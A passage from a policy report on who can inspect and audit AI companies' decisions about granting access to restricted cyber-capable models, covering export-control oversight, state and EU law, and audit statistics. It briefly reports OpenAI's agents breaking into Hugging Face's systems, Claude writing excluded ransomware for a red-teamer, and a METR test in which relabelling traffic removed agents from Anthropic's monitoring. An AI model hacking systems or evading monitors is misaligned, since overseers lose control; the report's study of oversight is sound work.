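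No judge ruled on Legion's claims. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

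Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his case over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose controls on Anthropic's models. But Legion had its service back and, as a small software company, had little commercial reason to pay for a test case.

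### The licensed company and its customers

The company that receives a letter is in a much better position than the customers who lose the service. It has the document, can apply for a licence, and has something to offer officials in return for a change. Anthropic used that position to negotiate. When Legion sued, Anthropic repeated a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Negotiating was a sensible way for Anthropic to get its products back, but it meant a customer had to bring the legal challenge.

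Anthropic has shown in its separate dispute with the Pentagon that it can litigate when it chooses to. The judge who had temporarily blocked the measures against it ruled in August that they were unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge again found retaliation. A related case was still pending in an appeals court. Anthropic was the named target of the measures, so unlike Legion, it did not have to prove its connection to the measures it was challenging.

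Customers also have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's public funding, even if they would have to move. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Officials could make the same argument about a security-testing firm that loses access to Mythos. The Canadian analyst could answer that the June directive restricted her directly because of her nationality.

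The table compares the firm's position under each company's programme with the positions of a licence applicant and a customer affected by a letter to its vendor.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Licence applicant | Vendor's customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it told? | Yes | Yes, by e-mail | Yes, before a denial is final | Only if the vendor tells it or the news gets out |
| Does it get reasons? | For account settings, but not failed verification | No promise of individual reasons | Yes, within security limits | No established right |
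| Can it answer? | Sometimes by trying again | Through a help form, or an appeal after a ban | Yes, within 20 days | Mainly through the vendor |
| Does someone new review it? | No published appeal | Possibly, after a ban | The head of BIS or a delegate | Possibly the head of BIS |
| Can a court intervene? | Under private law | Under private law | On narrow grounds | On narrow grounds, if it can prove the state caused its loss |

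The regulations let anyone "directly and adversely affected" appeal to the head of BIS, but it is unclear whether the customer qualifies. The customer could argue that its analyst's loss of access was a direct effect, and BIS could answer that the letter was addressed to Anthropic. An appeal would also take time, and the June controls lasted only 18 days, so the customer's quickest option would probably have been to ask Anthropic to get it onto the exemption list.

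## Who can inspect access decisions today?

An appeal, where there is one, covers a single refusal, so the twelve-person security-testing firm couldn't use it to learn whether Anthropic turns away small firms more often than large ones with similar evidence. An inspector would have to read many applicants' files to find that out. How useful the inspector is depends on whether it may see individual admissions and refusals, may publish what it finds, and can compel a change.

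Several bodies can read the files on export licences. Most bodies that monitor AI companies exist to check models, and few have a clear right to see who applied for access.

### Congress and the licence files

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires BIS to withhold licence applications and decisions from the public, even under a freedom-of-information request, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This protects exporters, whose applications can reveal designs, prices and customers. It also prevents a refused applicant from comparing its case with those that BIS approved.

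Congress is exempt from this secrecy. BIS must provide licence information if the chair or the senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls asks for it. The minority member's right matters because a chair from the president's own party may not want to embarrass the administration. The committee can't publish confidential details unless the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest.

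The House Foreign Affairs Committee released some of this licensing information in October 2021. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to the Chinese company Huawei, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC. Both companies were on the Entity List. The Commerce Department objected that the snapshot was arbitrary and could politicise licensing. The dollar figures may also overstate actual trade, because exporters may not ship everything a licence allows. But the release showed the public how much trade could continue with companies the government had restricted.

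Since August 2025, BIS has also had to send Congress a yearly report on applications to supply listed organisations in countries such as China. For each application, the report identifies the applicant, recipient, item and decision, so a committee no longer needs to know which cases to ask about. It would not cover a licence for the firm's Canadian analyst or a letter like the one to Anthropic in June.

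A committee can question officials in public, issue subpoenas and press for budget cuts, but it can't grant or cancel a licence. An ordinary member who wants to see the file behind the June directive has to persuade the chair or the senior minority member to ask for it.

Informal arrangements weaken even this right. The June list of exempted organisations was attached to an export-control letter, so a committee can demand it under the 2018 Act. The Act doesn't clearly cover the partner lists that White House officials reportedly began approving in July, or the review framework, which Washington is keeping private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A committee might need a subpoena to get these documents, and the majority party usually controls subpoenas.

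In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls the list of approved organisations potentially the most consequential part of the process. She wants officials to publish yearly statistics on their reviews, and to be required to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report. She thinks classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

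### A congressional inquiry into chipmaking tools

An inspector can learn a lot without opening a licence file. A House committee on competition with China asked the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, about their sales to China. It reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers had bought about $38 billion of equipment from the five in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, when the United States brought in its main restrictions. These purchases made up nearly 39% of the five companies' combined sales.

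Much of this trade was legal. The committee found that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules let some toolmakers sell to Chinese customers that their competitors could not supply. It recommended broader controls, coordinated with allies.

The inquiry tested whether the rules were achieving their purpose, but it could not show whether BIS had judged any particular application correctly, because sales totals don't include the evidence officials had. Similarly, an inspector of a vendor access programme who received only totals could learn that an AI company had refused 30% of small testing firms, but not whether those refusals were justified.

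### The auditors and the other departments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, can read licence files too, and can go to court if an agency withholds records. It publishes most of its reports but has to leave out confidential licence details. It can only recommend changes, though the agency must tell Congress in writing what it has done in response.

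The Commerce Department's inspector general has similar access and also publishes reports with recommendations. The inspector works inside the department and is supposed to be independent of it, but the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump removed more than a dozen from various agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The risk of dismissal might make an inspector hesitate to investigate a directive that the commerce secretary signed.

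Both offices usually take many months to complete an audit, far longer than the June controls lasted, so neither could realistically have helped a customer who had lost access. Either could still find out what evidence the secretary had, which nobody outside the government has been able to do.

Officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments have the most direct influence over a licence, since they can contest a decision before it is final. But they don't publish their views, and their job is to protect national security and foreign policy, so they have little reason to check whether BIS treats similar applicants alike. They also have no role when BIS doesn't consult them, which the head of BIS said happened in June.

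### Company boards

A company's board can inspect anything the company does, including every application to a vendor access programme. It can publish what it finds and order the staff to change the rules. Formally, this gives it more power than any of the government's inspectors has.

OpenAI has a safety and security committee of directors. Under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release. Its remit covers deployment, which could reasonably include decisions about who gets GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic has a separate trust, whose members hold no shares. The trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, but it does not supervise customer screening itself.

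The firm could ask either board to look into small testing companies' applications, but couldn't require it to. Directors may also be reluctant to publish evidence that their company refuses good customers. A board committee can correct bad decisions quickly if it looks for them, but outsiders usually can't verify that it did.

### Government testing and embedded evaluators

The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, have technical staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with both institutes. These arrangements are voluntary and cover models and safeguards, so a tester could find that Mythos can write a working exploit and still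 not learn which companies Anthropic refused.

Publication of CAISI's assessments is less certain than it was. De Mooy writes that, days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on them. CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July. The instruction may have had exceptions, or applied only to American models. In either case, the public would have less information about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict.

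Testers also can't examine a model they don't know about. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that in early 2026 the companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Employees usually get largely unrestricted access to these undisclosed models. The June letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a foreign employee could lawfully have used a more capable successor. The institute, which supports the controls, regards this as a loophole. Decisions about internal access may therefore involve more powerful models than those in a company's vendor access programme, and even fewer outsiders see those decisions.

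In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported Sam Altman's pledge that OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic had proposed in June that the law require independent evaluators, which gives some indication of what it might accept. The proposal, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give an evaluator the company's most capable models, unredacted versions of its risk report and model documentation, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review and say where it disagreed with the company. It could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish what it wanted, including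 how the company had treated it.

This would be a big improvement on the company reporting on itself. The proposal doesn't mention applicants' files, but it lets the evaluator ask about safeguards, and screening customers is arguably a safeguard. An evaluator could therefore ask how many malicious applicants got in. It would be harder to justify asking how many water utilities the company wrongly refused, because a refused utility is not a danger created by the model.

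### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the wording.

1. **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
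2. **An internal team:** its staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator:** an outsider independently assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree a different scope. Favourable audits of two companies might therefore not be comparable.

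At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA reports. They are also due to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards.

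The four layers concern what a model does and don't mention customers. An auditor might therefore examine whether Mythos stays inside a test environment without asking why Anthropic gave the model to one hospital before another. A company could add customer screening to the auditor's contract, but it doesn't have to. The auditor reports to the company's own directors, and the accord doesn't require publication.

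Enforcement of the accord is also weak. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Directors can still order changes, and the accord obliges them to have problems fixed.

Unlike the accord's auditors, the Federal Trade Commission can legally compel people and companies to provide evidence. Baker Botts expects the commission to use this power in its investigation of leading AI companies, requiring executives to testify and companies to produce documents.

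### Illinois: audits from 2028

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement in the United States. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the state Senate passed, sets out how the requirement works, though the enacted wording may differ in detail.

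The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computer operations. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor writes a report on whether the company substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

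The audit checks whether the company complies with its own safety framework, a published document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's framework required customers to pass certain checks before using Mythos, the auditor could examine whether Anthropic had carried out those checks, and might have to open individual files to do so. If the framework left out the vendor access programme, the auditor would have little reason to look at it.

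The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this further, because a risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs Mythos step by step to break into a hospital would seem to fall outside that part of the definition, although vendor access programmes are meant to stop people like him.

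The duty to report safety incidents has a similar gap. Anthropic would probably not have had to report April's unauthorised use of Mythos Preview under the Illinois definitions, because the group did not take the model's weights or cause any known damage.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A refused applicant can't sue under the law. The published report may worry a company more than the fine, particularly if the auditor says the company ignored its own rules.

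### California and New York

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency must work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards for the audits, but the final law mainly calls for criteria for choosing the auditors.

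AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell an audit covered by the law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains some sensible rules on independence. For example, auditors can't review their own work, or assign anyone who , in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, so it would show if a company had allowed only a superficial inspection. However, the auditor gives the report to that company, and the law doesn't require publication.

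The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register, so it has more power over them than over a company's access decisions. Both laws cover audits of the internal controls that state law requires. These audits could include customer screening if a company put it in the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish and follow. The firm still couldn't use either law to demand an audit of Anthropic's refusals.

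New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like the California and Illinois laws, it requires safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster notes that the act doesn't require yearly audits. New York officials may learn from these documents how a company manages dangerous models, but the documents don't list who applied for access or record why the company refused applicants.

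### What the European Union can demand

The EU has more power over AI companies than any American state. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information from a company and evaluate its general-purpose model. It can also require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw it. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

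EU law bears more directly on customer admission than the Illinois law does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025, lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks companies must manage, and it does not exclude attacks that a person directs. One of its examples of a safety measure is limiting access to vetted users. If a company relied on vetting to keep a risk acceptable, the AI Office could reasonably ask how the vetting worked and how often it failed. It might even need to see a sample of individual files.

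The Commission would have to protect trade secrets and personal data in anything it published. Its power to order changes is also limited, because the AI Act regulates the risk a model creates and gives nobody a right to use the model. If Anthropic admitted too many attackers, the Commission could tell it to screen applicants more strictly, but it would have much weaker grounds for telling Anthropic to admit a Lisbon hospital.

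### The existing bodies compared

| Body | Sees individual decisions? | Can publish? | Can compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Export licences, if its chair or senior minority member asks | Confidential details only if the full committee agrees | Not alone |
| GAO and Commerce's inspector general | Export licences | Yes, without confidential details | No, they recommend |
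| Other US departments | Licence applications sent to them | No | They can take a case up to the president |
| Company board | Yes, if it asks | Yes, if it chooses | Yes |
| AISI and CAISI | No, they test models | Some results | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their agreement | Depends on their agreement | Depends on their agreement |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not guaranteed | No duty to publish | Only through the board |
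| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | If the company's safety framework covers admission | The company publishes a redacted report | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California's registered auditors | If state law requires the control | The company receives the report | No |
| New York regulators | No routine access | Not individual decisions | Only on the Act's safety duties |
| EU AI Office | If needed to assess compliance | Within confidentiality limits | Yes, to reduce risk |

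## What would an audit of a company's access programme have to examine?

An auditor can test a model by asking it for a working exploit a thousand times and counting how often it complies. Decisions about people are harder to test. Anthropic would refuse the twelve-person security-testing firm once, based on the evidence in the firm's file that day, and there may be no agreed right answer to check the refusal against.

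Testing only the model also risks what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction error, in which correct findings about one part of a company lead to wrong conclusions about the whole. The paper's examples are mostly technical, such as auditing a company's safest product while a riskier version runs elsewhere, but the warning applies to admissions too. An auditor who checked only how Anthropic selected its Glasswing partners in April would have missed the group that reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a supplier.

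### Eight things to examine

| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Every dated version of the rules, including internal guidance | Give several outsiders the rules and the same files, and see whether they agree |
| Whether decisions follow the criteria | A complete decision log and the files behind it | Have independent reviewers decide a random sample again |
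| Consistency | Applicants' size, country and evidence | Compare matched applications that differ in one trait |
| Conflicts of interest | Sales records, investments, messages to reviewers | Check who intervened, and whether valuable customers did better with similar files |
| Monitoring | Warnings, response times, customers' exemptions | Send harmless requests that ought to trigger a warning |
| Revocation | Every withdrawal, with its reasons and any restoration | Decide a sample again, and check that access really ended |
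| Government requests | A register of each request and its legal basis | Compare the partner lists before and after |
| Security of applicants' data | Storage and deletion records, and who opened which file | Try to break in, and try to recover files the company should have deleted |

The rest of an audit depends on whether the programme's criteria are clear enough to apply consistently. OpenAI limits Daybreak to authorised defensive work, and an auditor can check authorisation by looking for a client's written permission. It is much harder to check whether an applicant will strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". If five careful outsiders apply that criterion to the same 30 files and keep reaching different answers, it is too vague for anyone to tell whether OpenAI followed it.

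### A complete log

The decision log has to include applicants rejected by software, partners the company invited, people who abandoned their applications and customers who received an exemption. Each entry needs the date, the version of the rules, the evidence, the reason and the name of whoever decided. Otherwise, a company could lower its reported refusal rate by recording difficult applicants as "incomplete" instead of refused.

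To check that the log is complete, an auditor can take a technical list of every account that can reach the restricted model and trace each account back to a decision in the log. Persona's records of its identity checks should also match the log, and the auditor's right to see those records needs to be settled in advance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for its data and could not give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely records.

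A bare list of outcomes is also easy to fake. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Software that saw only the final answers detected the switch no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better once it could see the model's internal workings. The simulation used small artificial models, but an auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of decisions marked "approved" or "refused" is in a similar position, and needs the files and messages behind those decisions.

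### Deciding a sample again

The most direct test is to give independent reviewers the files from a random sample of decisions. The reviewers shouldn't know what the company decided, and should see only the evidence it had at the time.

If an auditor examines 300 decisions and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the company's error rate is below about 1%. If the company got 1% of its decisions wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Six errors in 300 would put the rate between roughly 0.7% and 4.3%.

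Auditors need to sample refusals and admissions separately. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, the company refused about 509, so a random sample of 300 applicants would include only about 15 refusals. That is too few to measure how often refusals are mistaken, let alone to compare small firms with large ones.

The reviewers will disagree with each other too. If two of them differ on 8% of files, a company that differs from them on 9% is probably doing about as well as anyone could. The auditor should publish both figures.

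An auditor can also make the same mistakes as the company, especially if both use AI to read applications. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that decision-makers who share a model tend to reject the same people. Wrongful approvals can overlap in the same way. Suppose the company's software and the auditor's each miss 10% of forged applications. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of forgeries get past both, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. An auditor of Anthropic should therefore be wary of using Claude to re-read the applications.

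### Matched applications

Now suppose the company approves 80% of large applicants and 70% of small ones. Auditors usually want no more than a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of files they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. For 80% and 70%, this gives about 290 files per group. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090. A small tier may never have that many applicants, but there the auditor can read every file and avoid sampling altogether.

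Small firms may send weaker evidence, so a gap between the groups would not prove that the company treats them unfairly. The auditor can compare real applicants with similar certificates, contracts and references, but those applicants will still differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to copy a real file with the applicant's consent, change one trait, such as the number of employees from twelve to 1,200, and give the two versions to different reviewers. This usually takes fewer cases, because the two files are otherwise identical. If reviewers favoured the large firm in 12% of pairs and the small one in 2%, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

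Some traits should affect the outcome, such as whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. When the test shows that a trait changed the outcome, the company has to explain why.

An auditor who tests enough traits will find an apparent difference by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant. Kalkar and colleagues want the auditor to record the questions, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and to report later discoveries separately as exploratory.

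This part of the audit may require a company to reveal less of its secret technology than it fears. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between two groups' average scores, examining more answers generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's software was powerful enough to use them. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Their groups and models were artificial, but the reason for the result also applies here. The gap is a difference between outcomes, so the auditor mainly needs plenty of outcomes. If a company won't reveal how its screening software works, the auditor could ask for more files instead.

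### Test applications and the rare attacker

Reviewers who re-read a file will approve a good enough forgery, so the auditor has to submit some test applications whose correct outcome is already known. These might include one from a shell company with invented clients and one from a genuine small firm with modest paperwork, since refusing a legitimate applicant is also a failure.

A few test applications can't reliably show how often a company's screening fails. If the company catches all 20 test applications from shell companies, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Submitting many more would take up the reviewers' time and delay real applicants.

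The auditor also needs written permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and an auditor who submits false company documents would be at greater risk than most. A few senior managers should know about the test, but the ordinary reviewers should not. The company should be able to close any account the auditor obtains. The auditor should not forge passports, which is a crime in most places, but could use real ones with their owners' consent.

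Random sampling is almost useless for finding a rare attacker. If one of 10,000 approved users is malicious, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that user. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to examine 9,500 accounts, and might still not recognise the attacker.

An auditor does better to search where trouble is likely, for example by looking for accounts that share a payment card or a device, customers whose use changes abruptly, and stolen credentials on sale. Incident reports help too, because investigators can sometimes trace an attack on a hospital back to the account used to prepare it. These searches can find harmful admissions but can't show how common such admissions are, because the auditor looked in suspicious places. Mixing the results with those of the random sample would mislead readers about both.

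Searches also tend to find the kinds of fraud their designers had in mind. Goyal and colleagues trained software to recognise one type of lie told by language models. It scored 0.99 on that type and an average of 0.67 on new types, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. An auditor whose search is based on past cases of fake companies could similarly miss stolen accounts.

### From approval to use

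Some errors appear only after the company has approved access. To find them, an auditor can choose 50 grants and follow each one from the approval e-mail to the requests that the customer's staff made. The auditor can check that the administrator added only the people named in the application and that the safeguards changed only as described in the approval. The safeguards seem to have loosened too far for Graham Helton, the red-team writer, since Claude wrote ransomware, which his approval excluded.

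The same exercise can show whether legitimate users benefit. *After the Award* (2026), which concerns academics' access to frontier AI, recommends recording how many awards lead to substantive use, how long that takes, and whether the work is still active after a period such as 90 days. A count of admissions alone would include a water utility that was approved but never logged in, and so repaired nothing with its access.

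The auditor has to try to evade the monitoring as well as read the policy that describes it. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR found the system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring entirely. The test did not involve outside customers, but a similar gap in a vendor access programme would be just as hard to spot from a written policy.

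If a customer is exempt from data retention, the auditor may be unable to trace how the customer used its access after approval. The audit report should then state the share of access grants that the auditor could not trace past approval.

### Commercial interests and government requests

An auditor can learn little about a company's motives from its list of approved partners, and so needs to see how the company chose them. The auditor would check whether a salesperson wrote to the reviewer, whether an executive overruled a refusal and, if so, whether the applicant was about to sign a large contract. The auditor would also check whether the company has ever delayed an applicant that competes with it or with one of its investors.

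A register of government requests could help settle whether officials approve the companies' partner lists, as The Next Web reports. The White House's description of the process as voluntary would be more believable if the register showed that officials had seen ten lists and removed nobody. If names disappeared a day after officials telephoned, the company's staff did not really make those decisions. The register has to include oral requests, since a company under pressure might prefer not to write them down.

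### How sure the auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at each higher level the auditor takes less of what the company says on trust. Applied to admissions, the levels would look roughly like this. The costs are very uncertain estimates for broader safety audits, so auditing admissions alone might cost less.

| Level | Duration and cost | What it could establish | What could escape |
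|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The documents and staff's accounts match the published rules | Anything that staff misstate |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sampled decisions followed the rules | Unsampled cases and long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | No significant group of customers is missing from the log | Very sophisticated deception |
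| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company is determined to cheat | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the third and fourth not yet feasible. The second level seems right for a first audit of admissions, because at the first level the auditor would largely repeat the company's own account, which refused applicants already have and have little reason to trust.

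Companies have so far given outsiders less than the second level would require. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. In November OpenAI announced four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff it may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These arrangements are for investigating models, but an auditor of admissions working on the same terms might never speak to the reviewer who handles small firms.

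Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators combine direct access to systems, interviews and documents, because each can expose gaps in the others. They also discuss unannounced visits, which give a company no time to prepare its files. Such visits are harder to arrange when staff must vet and supervise the visitors, but an auditor already working in the building could ask for tomorrow's 20 decisions at short notice.

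### Privacy, trade secrets and classified information

An applicant's file can contain a passport, a selfie and a report on how to break into another organisation, such as a clinic. Most reviewers don't need the identity documents, so the company could replace names with codes and have a small separate team check those documents. The files should still show each applicant's country and size, because the auditor needs both for the matched comparisons. Applicants should be told when they apply that an auditor may read their file. In the public report, the auditor should merge very small groups, because a entry such as "one refused applicant from Malta" may identify a company.

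The files would also reveal the company's screening methods and customer list, which it has good reason to protect. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", closed environments where a few people can examine confidential records but not take them away. An auditor could work the same way on the AI company's own computer.

A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs tests inside an enclave and publishes a cryptographic proof tying the result to the exact program, data and model used. It was designed for testing models, but a similar program could calculate refusal rates without showing anyone the files. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), this protection fails if the chip's secret keys leak or the manufacturer mishandles its own,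 and outsiders must be able to trust the software inside. An enclave also can't detect whether the company left 200 refusals out of the data it supplied, so the auditor would still have to check the log.

Classified criteria are the hardest to audit, because an auditor can't check a decision against a rule they aren't allowed to read. Officials told a few technology companies in August that the review framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Someone with a security clearance could examine decisions made under classified criteria and publish only their number, the type of legal authority and whether they followed the rule. The government could also publish more of the rule. De Mooy points out that export controls have long stated the encryption strength at which they apply, while the government kept its methods of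 assessment secret.

When a company withholds something, it should give the auditor a reason, and a neutral arbitrator should settle any disagreement quickly. Kalkar and colleagues would also let the auditor report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is fair when the company could easily supply the files, but much less fair when a government has forbidden it to share them.

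### What the public report should contain

An auditor can give the company's board the full findings and publish a shorter version. The public version should let a refused applicant, a journalist or another auditor see what the auditor did and how far to rely on it. It should contain:

- the tiers, dates and versions of the rules that the auditor examined, and what they left out
- the level of assurance, who paid, and any ties between the auditor and the company
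- applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals by tier, region and size of applicant, with actual waiting times
- the size of each sample, how the auditor drew it, the error rates for admissions and refusals, and the margin of uncertainty
- the results of the matched and test applications, with the harmful users found by targeted search listed separately
- how many warnings a person read, how many grants nobody could trace, and how many revoked users regained access
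- the number of government requests, their legal basis and what the company did in response
- whether the auditor found weaknesses in the protection of applicants' data, without details that would help a thief
- whatever the company withheld or removed, and whether it affects the conclusions
- recommendations, the company's reply and any earlier problems it still hasn't fixed

The company should be able to correct factual errors and remove secrets, but not to remove a finding because it is embarrassing. This is already in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, though it reserves the right to approve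 reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. An auditor examining a vendor access programme for the first time would almost certainly be new to the company, so Anthropic's right of approval could cover the reports outsiders most need.

The findings will also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them change materially, and Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Because programmes' rules sometimes change within weeks, a yearly report could describe an application process that no longer exists.

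## Which outside institutions would such an audit need?

An audit would need an admission standard written by someone other than the company or the auditor. Suppose an auditor reviews 300 small security firms that Anthropic refused and would have admitted 60 of them. If Anthropic replies that the auditor is too lenient, there is no way to say who is right without such a standard. The standard could list the evidence a twelve-person firm has to supply and the grounds on which a company may not refuse it, though it couldn't settle every case.

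The finding is also unreliable if the auditor is incompetent or careless. Outside institutions have to accredit auditors, checking their skills and their independence from the company, and inspect their finished work, because a well-qualified auditor can still skim the files.

The 60 firms gain nothing directly from the audit. They need a body that can hear their appeals, and a second body that can make Anthropic stop if it keeps making the same mistake. A hospital attacked by an approved user needs somewhere to report the attack, so that investigators can trace it to an account. Foreign users, such as a Portuguese water company, need a channel of their own because they have no member of Congress to write to.

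| Function | What happens if nobody does it | Who shouldn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting admission standards | Auditors can only apply each company's own rules | The companies alone, or their biggest customers |
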